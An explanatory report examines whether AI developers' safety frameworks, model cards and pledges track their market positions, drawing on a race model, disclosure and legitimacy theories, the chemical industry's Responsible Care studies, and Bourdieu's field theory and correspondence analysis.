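# Do AI developers' published safety commitments follow their market positions?

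## AI developers, their safety documents and their market positions

Companies that train general-purpose AI models, called developers here, publish a good deal about the dangers of their products, including policies on what they will do if a model becomes able to help someone build a biological weapon, safety test results for each new model, and promises to governments. What they publish varies widely. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, maintain detailed policies and revise them, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek has published no such policy. The companies also differ in commercial standing, by factors of ten or more on some measures. These two differences may be connected, but checking this requires defining both "commitment" and "standing".

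### Three kinds of document

In a safety framework, a developer states which severe risks it tests for, at what thresholds it acts and what it will then do. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, the Frontier Safety Framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reproduces the central rule of OpenAI's framework. A model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. Under this rule, OpenAI does not release such a model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk, and OpenAI itself decides when it has done so. At the "Critical" level,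 which includes models that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

Safety frameworks have several audiences. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) expect regulators to check the frameworks against the law, investors to look for exposure to AI risk, companies that build on the models to look for liabilities they might inherit, and campaigners to look for gaps. European and Californian law now refer to these documents, so some of their content is no longer wholly voluntary.

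A model card reports an existing model's capabilities, tests and limits, whereas a safety framework makes conditional promises about future models. Developers often call longer model cards system cards. In its card for deep research, a ChatGPT feature that compiles reports from the web, OpenAI judged that the model, before safeguards were added, was close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Outside researchers and rating organisations read these cards most closely, because a card is often the only public evidence of whether a developer ran the tests that its framework calls for.

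A pledge is a public promise about safety that a developer makes outside its own framework, to a government, to other firms or to the public. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more have joined since. Because pledges are short and many firms sign the same text, officials and journalists can easily see who has signed but struggle to see how the signatories differ.

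### Who has published a framework

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, following an idea METR had introduced that year. Four of the largest American developers, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety matters, that July. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. All six had published a framework by December 2025, when METR counted twelve. The other six came from Elon Musk's xAI, the chip maker Nvidia, the American coding start-up Magic, Cohere of Canada, Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates.

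Some well-known developers are missing from that list. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), in which the nonprofit and a panel of outside experts grade companies on safety, found that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai had no published framework. It also recommended that Mistral, the leading European developer, publish a full one.

### Four measures of market position

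Market position is a developer's standing relative to its rivals. It can mean the capability of its models, its AI revenue, its number of users or its company valuation, and a developer can rank first on one of these measures and low on another.

Capability is the hardest of the four to express as a single number. Researchers compare models on shared sets of test problems, and the ranking changes as new models come out. A crude substitute is the list of nine "leading AI companies" that the Future of Life Institute chose to grade in its index: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia are not on it. The nine differ widely in capability, and only some are frontier developers, meaning those whose models are among the most capable at a given date. Anthropic and OpenAI clearly are. According to the index, the US government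 restricted the release of a model from each of them in 2026, citing national security in Anthropic's case.

The revenue figures for Anthropic and OpenAI are less reliable than they look. Anthropic took in about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and OpenAI $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Anthropic published its own figure before its stock-market listing, while OpenAI's came from an unnamed person familiar with the matter. Part of the gap also comes from different accounting methods. Anthropic includes sales made through cloud partners in its revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT.

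"Annualized" revenue, which AI companies like to announce, needs even more care. It adds a yearly projection of recent usage to the revenue from active subscriptions. OpenAI's annualized revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, according to a Wall Street Journal report that the Hindustan Times carried as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Four times its actual third-quarter revenue would be $40 billion.

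Profit would be a worse measure of market position than revenue, because a rise in a company's value can increase its reported loss. Anthropic's prospectus showed a pre-tax loss of about $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but an operating loss of only $693 million. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026), most of the difference came from accounting charges on convertible notes and similar instruments, and these charges grew because the company had become more valuable.

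OpenAI has a large lead in user numbers. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that OpenAI told investors ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of weekly active users, which implies roughly 1.18 billion people a week. Anthropic's prospectus instead reports more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months. The five largest accounted for about a quarter of its revenue. Ranking the companies by users alone would miss that a business that depends on a few big corporate buyers has different people to reassure from one with a billion casual users.

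Corporate value is available for more of the firms than any other figure, but it is the least specific to AI. The table's values for listed companies come from Infobae's *El poder de las tecnológicas* (2026), published on 30 November. OpenAI is private, so its figure is the valuation from its latest funding round. xAI has no separate value because SpaceX owns it, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. Nvidia's revenue figure comes from NDTV's *iPhone vs AI चिप!* (2026).

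| Developer | Among the nine "leading AI companies", July 2026 | AI revenue, latest reported quarter | Users or customers, autumn 2026 | Corporate value, late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | no | – | – | $3.67 trillion |
| Nvidia | no | $107.6 billion* (data-centre business, mainly chips) | – | $3.61 trillion |
| Google (Alphabet) | yes | – | – | $3.50 trillion |
| Amazon | no | – | – | $2.79 trillion |
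| xAI | yes | – | – | $1.85 trillion (all of SpaceX) |
| Meta | yes | – | – | $1.61 trillion |
| Anthropic | yes | $16.96 billion* | over 11,900 customers at $100,000 or more a year* | $1.34 trillion |
| OpenAI | yes | $10 billion* | about 1.18 billion weekly users* | $1.25 trillion* (funding round) |
| Alibaba | yes | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek | yes | – | – | – |
| Mistral | yes | – | – | – |
| Z.ai | yes | – | – | – |

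*An asterisk marks a figure that does not come from audited annual accounts. A dash marks a gap in the data, not a zero.*

The table's measures rank the developers differently. Microsoft and Nvidia are the most valuable companies in it, each worth more than Anthropic and OpenAI combined, but neither leads in models. Nvidia's very large AI revenue comes from the hardware that other developers use to train and run their models. Anthropic has more revenue than OpenAI but far fewer users. Alphabet's value includes YouTube and search advertising, and SpaceX's includes rockets and satellites, so neither value is a good measure of Google's or xAI's position as an AI developer.

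Market value also changes too quickly to serve as a fixed label. Nvidia was worth $4.93 trillion on 30 October, according to The Straits Times' *Apple overtakes Nvidia to become world’s most valuable company* (2026), and had lost more than a quarter of that a month later. Anthropic's value also depends on which shares are counted. The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026) put the company at $1.27 trillion after its first day of trading on 19 November, or $1.75 trillion "fully diluted", which includes shares that holders of options and similar rights can still claim. Anthropic was worth about as much as OpenAI on the lower figure and 40% more on the higher one, which is usually the fairer comparison with a private funding round. By 4 December, Anthropic's value without the unclaimed shares had risen to about $1.66 trillion, according to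 the German investor site Aktiencheck in *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* (2026).

The twelve firms are also not independent of one another. Nvidia and Google both bought shares in Anthropic alongside its listing, and OpenAI is one of Nvidia's major customers. A statistical test that treats the firms as separate observations will therefore overstate the strength of the evidence.

### What it could mean for commitments to track position

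The claim that safety commitments follow the market can mean different things. The simplest is that firms with stronger market positions promise more. Researchers can test this at a single date by comparing the contents of the documents, or a rating of them, with a measure of market position.

Whether the publication of safety frameworks appears to follow market position depends on how position is measured. Every developer in the table with a known value is worth more than a trillion dollars and has published a framework, which fits the claim. The list of leading AI companies fits it poorly, because Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia are not on the list but have frameworks, while four firms on the list have none. Size also cannot fully explain publication, since Magic and Cohere have published frameworks and Alibaba, a far larger company, has not. The eight developers in the table with frameworks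 are all American and the other four are Chinese or French, so home country may explain some of the apparent effect of market position.

Whether one developer has committed to more than another can depend on which provisions are counted. All twelve frameworks that METR compared contain some provision for accountability and for updates, but only nine set capability thresholds and eight state conditions for halting development. Those eight include the framework from Magic, a small company, but not Amazon's.

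Another version of the claim is that a firm's promises change when its market position changes. Testing this requires comparing successive versions of the firm's documents with dated figures for its position. Anthropic, the obvious case to study, had revenue of $41 million in 2023 and was worth around $20 billion as recently as 2024. According to Aktiencheck's figures, it overtook OpenAI in quarterly revenue in the second quarter of 2026. During its rise it also loosened its promise to pause development, and when it listed its shares some safety advocates accused it of abandoning its commitments, according to *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by the Hindustan Times.

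That sequence is only suggestive. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped their pause pledges, some of them citing what competitors do. Not all of these companies rose as Anthropic did, and OpenAI lost its revenue lead. When firms whose market positions are moving differently loosen the same promise at about the same time, pressure on the whole industry explains it at least as well as any one firm's change of rank. Separating the two explanations would require a firm whose position changed while its rivals' did not, or one that left its safety commitments unchanged through a large gain or loss in position.

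Firms in different market positions may also promise different things, without some promising more than others. OpenAI's framework covers biological and chemical threats, cyberattacks and AI systems that speed up their own improvement. Cohere, which sells mainly to businesses, wrote about malware, child sexual exploitation, insecure code and outputs that lead to illegal discrimination. Nvidia's framework covers unlawful discrimination at scale alongside weapons and cyberattacks. METR also noted that xAI and Magic rely on numerical benchmark scores much more heavily than most of the others. A rating that rewards preparation for catastrophes will put Cohere near the bottom, perhaps rightly on that subject, but it cannot show whether Cohere's choice of risks suits a company with its customers. To test for such differences, a researcher has to record what each document covers before rating its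 quality, and then check whether firms in similar positions made similar choices.

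## What economic and organisational theories predict

Economists and sociologists disagree about why some firms promise more than others. Some theories attribute the difference to a firm's lead over its nearest rival, others to its safety record, the criticism it attracts or its standing among its peers. Still others predict that the documents will reflect none of these, because firms copy one another's texts.

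### A race in which precautions cost time

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a contest between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety precautions s between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. When µ is high, differences in capability affect who wins much more than differences in precautions do. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0. The enmity e runs from 0 (the team does not mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

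Suppose that every team can see every other team's capability. The leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ and chooses safety s. If the runner-up lets the leader win, it gets 1 − e with probability s and nothing otherwise, which is worth s(1 − e) on average. To overtake, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which makes up for the capability it lacks. It then wins, and its expected payoff is about s − Δ. Overtaking does not pay as long as

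s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader's payoff from winning is its safety level, s, so it chooses the highest s it can without losing the race. This is s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ is at least e.

For example, suppose five teams are racing with µ = 2 and e = 0.5. If the leader has a capability of 1.9 and the runner-up 1.85, the lead is 0.05, the leader's safety is 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90%. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5 instead, the runner-up could win with a level just under 0.45, which is worth more to it than the 0.25 it would get by letting the leader win. If the leader's capability were only 0.9 and the runner-up's 0.4, the lead would be 0.5, and the leader could be completely safe and still win. A study that recorded only each AI developer's rank would miss this difference, because both leaders rank first even though the less capable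 one is far safer.

Extra competitors can also raise the risk of disaster by making a narrow lead more likely. With the same µ and e, the model's average risk is about 23% for two teams and 45% for five.

These results depend on what the teams know. Armstrong and colleagues show that if each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. In the five-team example, the team with a capability of 1.9 chooses a safety level of 0.63 and the team with 0.9 chooses 0.30, which reverses their order. If no team knows even its own capability, all of them choose µ/(en), here 0.8, and position has no effect. AI developers are somewhere between these cases, since outsiders can test released models but not unreleased ones.

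The model with public capabilities predicts that a leader will tighten its published commitments as its lead grows and loosen them as its lead shrinks, even if it stays in first place. Anthropic's revised framework is similar in that it makes a pause depend partly on the company's lead. A leader that kept strict commitments as a rival caught up, or relaxed them as it pulled further ahead, would count against the model.

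The model has a single prize and no customers, courts or regulators, which limits how far it applies here. Its s is the care a team actually takes, which corresponds to a published framework only if the framework constrains the firm. When capabilities are public, the formula gives only the leader's level of safety, so it does little to explain why a developer far behind the leader, such as Cohere, publishes a framework.

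### Good records and bad publicity

Voluntary disclosure theory, also called signalling theory, predicts that if investors and customers cannot tell careful firms from careless ones, they will treat every firm as average. A better-than-average firm loses by this, so it has a reason to publish its record. Once it does, the average quality of the silent firms falls, and the best of them then has a reason to publish too.

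This works only if the evidence is hard to fake. In a 2012 lecture on pollution and company value, *Environmental Performance, Economic Performance, and Environmental Disclosure*, the accounting researcher Peter Clarkson describes such evidence as objective indicators that inferior firms would find difficult to mimic. Any AI developer can write that safety is its priority, but a careless one would find it much harder to publish good results from a named outside tester.

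On this theory, commitments follow a firm's safety record, and market position matters only if stronger firms also have better records. Stronger firms might have better records because safety costs money. Clarkson and his co-authors studied 242 American firms in four polluting industries between 1990 and 2003, comparing firms that went on to improve their environmental performance with similar firms that remained poor performers. Two years before the change, the improvers stood on average at the 63rd percentile for return on assets, a measure of profitability, and the others at the 47th. The improvers' profitability then grew further after the change, so the study supports influence in both directions between profit and environmental performance. If the same holds in AI, rich developers would have better records and more to disclose, so revenue would correlate with disclosure even though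 it did not directly cause anyone to publish.

The evidence would count against signalling theory if developers with good records stayed silent, or if developers with poor records published as much checkable detail as those with good records.

Legitimacy theory, one of what Clarkson calls socio-political theories, predicts nearly the opposite. Companies depend on public acceptance, so those that risk losing it through a poor record or bad press say more to try to change people's opinion of them. AI developers with more public exposure should then publish more, and user numbers should predict how much they publish better than model capability does. The evidence on who has published a framework fits this badly. Magic, which few consumers know, has one, while the much better-known DeepSeek does not.

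A company with a poor record also has reasons to keep quiet, since disclosure can frighten investors. In *Strategic Environmental Disclosure and Financial Materiality*, Kim and Cheng (2024) studied how firms listed on the two main American stock exchanges handled this tension. Earlier work had focused on firms advertising good environmental news and hiding bad news. Kim and Cheng found support for a different mechanism based on financial materiality, roughly whether information would matter to an investor. Counting pages could miss this kind of selection, because an AI developer might publish at length on subjects that carry little financial risk.

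The timing of publications is a fairly clear test of legitimacy theory. The theory fails if a developer publishes no more after heavy criticism than it did before, or if obscure developers publish as much as notorious ones. An increase after a scandal would support the theory, unless the developer's record had improved in the meantime and given it better news to report.

### Conformity and imitation

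Sociologists have long suspected that conformity follows an inverted U, with the most conformity in the middle of a status order. Phillips and Zuckerman (2001) set out to strengthen the basis for this conjecture in *Middle-Status Conformity*. High-status firms can break with convention because nobody doubts that they belong, while low-status firms have little to gain from following it because their audience does not take them seriously anyway. Firms in the middle follow convention most closely because they have standing to lose and some hope of rising.

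Phillips and Zuckerman restricted the claim to particular kinds of actors, status structures and actions. They tested it in legal services in Silicon Valley and in investment advice, two markets that they judged to meet these conditions. The AI market may not meet them. Status also differs from the four measures of market position, because it depends on whom peers and customers regard as important. Nvidia's high market value, for example, does not make it a model for other developers' safety policies.

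A researcher could test the theory on AI developers by measuring how closely each framework follows the common template, perhaps by counting how many of METR's common elements it contains. Middle-ranking developers should score highest. The leaders would be more informative than the weak firms, because several other theories also predict that weak firms publish little. If similarity to the template rose steadily to the top, middle-status conformity would be wrong. A peak in the middle would be hard to establish, because dividing the twelve published frameworks into top, middle and bottom leaves four in each group.

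The last theory concerns both what firms write and whether they act on it. John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations often adopt formal rules because the rules make them look legitimate, while daily work goes on much as before, a gap known as decoupling. Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that three kinds of pressure make organisations in the same industry grow more alike: coercive pressure from laws and powerful outsiders, normative pressure from shared professional values, and mimetic pressure to copy others.

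King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, applied these ideas to voluntary industry standards, where coercion may be no more than embarrassment in front of other chief executives. AI developers face all three pressures in some form. European and Californian law refer to safety frameworks, the Frontier Model Forum brings together safety staff from rival firms, and a company writing its first framework can read earlier ones.

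If imitation is strong, published commitments will converge regardless of the firms' market positions. This prediction conflicts with that of the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who expected participants in different positions to say different things. Imitation also makes signalling harder, because a shared standard can act as what King and Lenox call a "smoke screen". If firms respond to public pressure in their own ways, outsiders can learn something from the differences, but careless firms are harder to identify once every firm has adopted the same code.

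The frameworks have only partly converged so far, since a third of those METR compared state no conditions for halting development. If such differences last and correlate with market position, imitation is not enough to explain the texts. Evidence against decoupling would have to show that firms that promise more also do more in practice.

### Two tests from older industries

The American chemical industry tried a voluntary safety programme a generation before AI developers did. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main trade body, launched Responsible Care, with ten principles and six codes containing over 100 management practices. The codes required members to work on reducing waste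 but did not specify by how much. Members set their own targets and graded their own progress, and at the time of King and Lenox's study the association had never expelled one for falling short. AI developers also grade their own progress when their safety frameworks let them decide whether they have reduced a risk far enough.

King and Lenox used emissions reports that American law requires factories to file. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. A facility that emitted more than expected was rated dirtier than its peers. To measure visibility, they asked business students which of the companies or brands they recognised.

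Larger firms, better-known firms and firms more focused on chemicals joined more often, as did firms that were dirtier than their peers or worked in dirtier parts of the industry. A rough calculation from the published coefficients suggests that size and working in a dirtier part of the industry mattered most in 1990. A firm with average values on every measure had about a 3% chance of being a member. An increase of one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between firms) in either size or the dirtiness of its part of the industry would raise that chance to about 9%. The same increase in either visibility or dirtiness relative to peers would raise it to about 5%. A firm whose name every student recognised would have had a 25% chance, but very few firms were that well known.

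This fits legitimacy theory much better than signalling theory, which predicts that the cleanest firms would join first. However, the trade association required every member to adopt Responsible Care, so the figures partly reflect which firms wanted a lobby group in Washington. Companies may likewise have several reasons for joining the Frontier Model Forum.

King and Lenox's data show no sign that joining the programme sped up firms' improvement. In their main analysis, members improved relative to their peers more slowly than non-members did, by about a ninth of a standard deviation a year. The difference was no longer statistically significant when they compared each firm only with itself over time, but that stricter method relies on the few firms that joined or left after 1990, so it provides only weak evidence for or against an effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more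 carefully at the start and so looked dirtier than they were. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, and most of the acceleration after 1990 came from firms outside the programme.

In a later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) estimated that participation in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants, at a time when the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year. They followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Dirty firms were more likely to join, so simply comparing members with non-members would be misleading. They instead predicted participation from other information, such as the characteristics of a firm's other plants and whether the firm had belonged to the association before the programme existed. Their method assumes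 that this information affects a plant's pollution only through membership, which is open to dispute. Still, two studies with different methods found no benefit, and decoupling easily explains this.

Both studies describe a programme without outside inspection. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, a study of accidents at chemical plants, notes that Responsible Care made independent certification compulsory in 2005. King and Lenox also point to the American nuclear industry, whose self-regulation one detailed study judged highly successful. A government regulator backed that industry's self-regulatory body and could order a shutdown. We should therefore expect decoupling when nobody outside can check or enforce a promise, and less of it where AI developers face real inspection.

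Environmental reports are more comparable to AI safety documents, because firms choose what to put in them. Clarkson, Li and colleagues (2008), in *Revisiting the relation between environmental performance and environmental disclosure*, examined voluntary disclosures by 191 firms in the five most polluting American industries. As Clarkson's lecture explains, they scored the disclosures on 95 items, of which 79 were "hard" items that outsiders could verify and 16 were "soft" claims about such things as vision and strategy. They measured environmental performance using the same emissions reports as King and Lenox, along with the share of waste that each firm recycled.

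Cleaner firms disclosed more, as signalling theory predicts, but the difference was small. A firm that ranked ten places higher in its industry for recycling ranked only about one and a half places higher for disclosure. The kind of disclosure differed more clearly. Firms with poor recycling records still published, but they relied more on soft claims that nobody could check. These made up 51% of the total score for the 61 firms with poor records and 34% for the 61 with good ones. Signalling theory therefore better predicted how much firms disclosed, while legitimacy theory better predicted what kind of thing they wrote.

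In an AI developer's safety documents, a numerical threshold or a dated test result would count as a hard statement, and a sentence about taking risks seriously would count as a soft one. A rating that adds hard and soft statements together could hide the most useful difference.

The chemical and environmental studies also had two advantages that research on AI developers lacks. They covered hundreds of firms, and they measured firms' practices using legally required reports, which were separate from the firms' promises. Without such a measure, readers often cannot tell from the text alone whether a detailed framework is a careful developer's honest signal or a careless developer's attempt to repair its reputation. The table lists each theory's prediction and the observation that would best distinguish it from the others.

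| Theory | Predicted relation between position and commitment | Observation that would separate it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Race model, capabilities public | The leader's commitments rise with the size of its lead | The leader loosens its promises as the runner-up catches up, although the ranking stays the same |
| Race model, capabilities private | Commitments rise with a firm's own capability | Promises follow a firm's own capability and do not react to news about rivals |
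| Signalling | Commitments rise with the safety record, and with market position only if strong firms have better records | Among firms of similar size, those with better records publish more checkable detail |
| Legitimacy | Commitments rise with visibility and criticism | Soft statements multiply after a scandal, without any improvement in the record |
| Middle-status conformity | Inverted U, with most conformity in the middle | The highest-status firms depart from the common template while middle-ranking firms keep to it |
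| Imitation and decoupling | Flat, because texts converge whatever the position | Documents become more alike while independent checks still find large differences in practice |

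## Bourdieu's homology and how it is tested

Pierre Bourdieu (1930–2002) expected what people say to depend on their social position, whereas theories of imitation predict convergence. He used the term homology for a match between the structure of positions and the structure of statements and actions. On this view, two equally strong firms may make different commitments if their strength comes from different sources.

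Bourdieu developed this idea mostly by studying writers, artists and academics. The book chapter *Fields of Cultural Production* points out that he rarely dealt with organisations directly. Two of his later works are exceptions: *The Social Structures of the Economy*, on the French market for new houses, and a study of French literary publishers, which is the closest precedent for a study of AI developers.

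### Fields, capital and position-takings

A field is an arena in which participants compete for a shared stake and each one's position depends on everyone else's. Bourdieu and Wacquant (1992) compare it to a card game, in which the players are rivals but all believe the game is worth playing. Unlike a card game, a field has no inventor and no written rules, and some players compete by trying to change how it works.

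Capital is any resource that gives power in a field, and its value varies from one field to another. Knowledge of ancient Greek, for example, is more useful in a classics department than in house building, where it has no value. In *The Social Structures of the Economy*, Bourdieu says firms have several kinds of capital, including financial, technological, commercial and symbolic. A Collège de France text on his work describes symbolic capital as recognition that builds up over all the earlier struggles in a field, so older participants usually have more of it. An established publisher, for example, can make an unknown author respectable by publishing their work.

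Bourdieu and Wacquant picture each player with piles of coloured tokens, one colour for each kind of capital. A player's position depends on the number of tokens and the mix of colours. A cloud-computing company with huge revenue and few admired researchers could hold as many tokens as a laboratory with little revenue and many admired researchers, but the two would still have reason to play differently. A player's past also matters, since a firm that has just doubled its tokens may take different risks from one that has just lost half.

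A position-taking is what a participant says, publishes or does, as distinct from the position it holds. A publisher's position-takings are mainly its choices of books, and an AI developer's would include its safety framework. If there is a homology, firms with similar positions will have similar position-takings, and the main divisions among the positions will reappear among the position-takings. The firms need not intend this, since Bourdieu insisted that participants can end up different without trying to.

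Bourdieu also used "homology" for a similarity between two fields. According to an article on field theory from the French research site Politika, similar oppositions structure different fields, so a participant in one has a counterpart in another. Small literary publishers, for instance, rely on small independent bookshops, which hold a similar position among booksellers. The question about AI developers concerns only the match between positions and position-takings within one field.

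Researchers also have to decide who is in the field. Bourdieu thought only investigation could settle this, because participants argue about who belongs. His rule was that a field ends where its effects end. He doubted, for example, that all the choirs, theatre groups and reading clubs in an American state formed a field, since they would have little effect on one another. By the same rule, Nvidia belongs in a field of AI developers only if its standing among them helps explain what it publishes about its own models.

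### Writing for peers and writing for outsiders

*The Market of Symbolic Goods* (Bourdieu, 1984) describes how European artists and intellectuals gradually freed themselves from the aristocracy and the Church, which had imposed aesthetic and moral demands on them. A field is autonomous to the extent that its participants work for the judgement of their peers, and heteronomous to the extent that they work for outside powers such as the state or the market. A poet whose readers are mostly other poets is near the autonomous end, and a novelist who writes to a best-seller formula is near the other. Quick commercial success can damage a reputation near the autonomous end, which is why Bourdieu described the literary field as the economic world reversed.

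Autonomy is a matter of degree. Economic and political pressures affect even a fairly autonomous field, but its participants respond according to their positions in it. When the price of translation rights to American best-sellers rises, a large publisher may bid more, while a small one looks for an unknown Catalan novelist to translate instead.

This matters for comparing AI developers because similar documents can have different causes. Two firms might write alike because they hold similar positions, or because both write for the same regulator or investors. The second would be a case of heteronomy.

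### The study of French publishers

Bourdieu first published the study in French in 1999. It is available in English as *A conservative revolution in publishing* (2008) and in Portuguese as *Uma revolução conservadora na edição* (2018). He and his colleagues combined statistics on firms with 38 long interviews, mainly with publishers and editors, and also with translators, critics and others in the trade.

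Bourdieu's sample was 61 publishers that brought out French or translated literature between July 1995 and July 1996. He wanted the firms whose relations made up the field, not a representative sample of the trade, so he left out paperback reprinters, textbook publishers, book clubs and firms too small to affect anyone else. Ownership was a harder problem because many publishers belonged to larger groups, so his team examined the subsidiaries case by case and kept those that seemed to choose their own books. Anyone studying AI developers would face the same decision about xAI, which SpaceX owns.

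Bourdieu described each publisher with sixteen variables in five groups.

| Group | Variables |
|---|---|
| Legal form and size | Legal form; an index of size; number of employees |
| Ties to other publishers | Whether another publisher holds shares; which company distributes the books |
| Weight in the market | Best-seller ranking; whether it published a national prizewinner; whether it published a member of a prize jury; state subsidies for translation |
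| Symbolic capital | Founding date; location of head office; standing of its past authors; whether it published a French Nobel laureate |
| Foreign literature | Share of titles that are translations; whether it published a foreign Nobel laureate; languages it translates from |

Bourdieu had to improvise some of his measures. Publishers did not disclose their print runs, so he used two magazines' best-seller lists and gave a publisher 15 points for a first place, 14 for a second and so on. To measure accumulated prestige, he took the 80 contemporary French authors who appeared most often in 28 literary histories, dictionaries and anthologies, and gave each publisher a point for every text of theirs it had published. Both measures relied on sources outside the firms, which made it harder for a publisher to improve its score by describing itself well.

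### From a table of answers to a map

Multiple correspondence analysis turns this kind of table into a map on which firms with similar answers lie close together. It suits categories such as legal form, which cannot be meaningfully averaged.

The analyst builds a table with one row for each firm and one column for each possible answer, and enters a 1 where the firm gave that answer and a 0 where it did not. The analyst must first group quantities into bands, as Bourdieu did when he sorted publishers into those with 1 to 3 employees, 4 to 9, 10 to 40 and so on.

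The next step is to work out how far apart any two firms are. A question on which they agree adds nothing. For a question on which they differ, the analyst adds 1/f for each of the two answers, where f is the share of all firms that gave that answer. Dividing the total by the number of questions, Q, gives the squared distance:

d² = (1/Q) × the sum of (1/f₁ + 1/f₂) over the questions on which the two firms differ.

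Suppose there are ten publishers and two questions. Two publishers have published a Nobel laureate and eight have not, while five are old firms and five are new. A difference on the Nobel question contributes 1/0.2 + 1/0.8 = 6.25, and a difference in age contributes 1/0.5 + 1/0.5 = 4. The squared distance between two publishers that differ on both is the average, (6.25 + 4)/2 = 5.125.

The Nobel question counts for more in this sum because one of its answers is rare, and dividing by a small share gives a large number. The weighting makes up for such a question separating fewer pairs of publishers. Two publishers drawn at random, with the same one allowed to come up twice, differ on the Nobel question 32% of the time and in age 50% of the time. Multiplying each percentage by the question's contribution gives 0.32 × 6.25 = 2 and 0.5 × 4 = 2. So every yes-or-no question has the same total influence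 on the map, however lopsided its answers are.

It also means that a very rare answer, or a mistake in recording one, can push a firm far away from all the others. In Bourdieu's main analysis, only two of the 56 publishers were in the category for the distributor Flammarion-Gallimard, so 1/f for that answer is 28. Bourdieu's team used a version of the method that lets analysts leave selected answers out when they construct the map.

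Drawing all the distances exactly would usually take far more than two dimensions. The method therefore finds the direction in which the firms are most spread out and makes it the first axis. The second axis is the direction at right angles to the first that captures as much of the remaining spread as possible, and later axes follow in the same way. With only two yes-or-no questions, two axes capture everything. If both Nobel publishers in the example are old firms, the map looks like this:

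| Type of publisher | Number | Place on axis 1 | Place on axis 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old, with a Nobel laureate | 2 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Old, without one | 3 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| New, without one | 5 | −0.75 | 0.25 |

The old Nobel publishers and the new firms are 2.25 apart on the first axis and 0.25 apart on the second. The squares of these distances add up to 5.125 again, so the map has preserved the distance. The first axis accounts for 75% of the total spread, measured as variance, because older publishers are more likely to have Nobel laureates. If one of the Nobel publishers were old and the other new, the two questions would be unrelated. Each axis would then account for 50%, and neither would be the main division.

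The calculation produces an axis without an interpretation, so the analyst looks at which answers lie at each end and which did most to determine the axis, then chooses a name such as "total capital". Other analysts may reasonably prefer another name.

Finally, the analyst can add supplementary firms or answers to the finished map without affecting its axes. Bourdieu did this with five of his 61 publishers, including Harlequin, which publishes popular fiction in translation. An analyst can use the same technique to test for homology without assuming it, by building the map from positions alone and adding the position-takings afterwards.

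Bourdieu preferred correspondence analysis to the more common method of regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with one factor while holding others constant. He thought a firm's size, age and prestige had meaning only in relation to one another and to other firms' resources, so separating them would misdescribe the field. According to Rouanet, Ackermann and Le Roux (2000), in *The Geometric Analysis of Questionnaires*, he did not regard correspondence analysis as just one tool among others.

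### What the map of publishers showed

The first axis ran from publishers with a lot of every kind of capital to publishers with very little of any. Seven publishers, including Gallimard, Le Seuil and Flammarion, were at the top. Most were large and all were old, with famous authors and best-sellers. Nineteen very small firms, many of them outside Paris, were at the bottom, with no best-sellers or national prizes.

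The second axis separated publishers by their mix of capital. Independent publishers, large and small, were at one end, and medium-sized firms, mostly subsidiaries of large groups, were at the other. The medium-sized firms had money and good distribution but little current prestige, though some had been distinguished in the past. The third axis separated publishers that translated little, and mainly from less common languages, from those that translated a lot, mainly from English.

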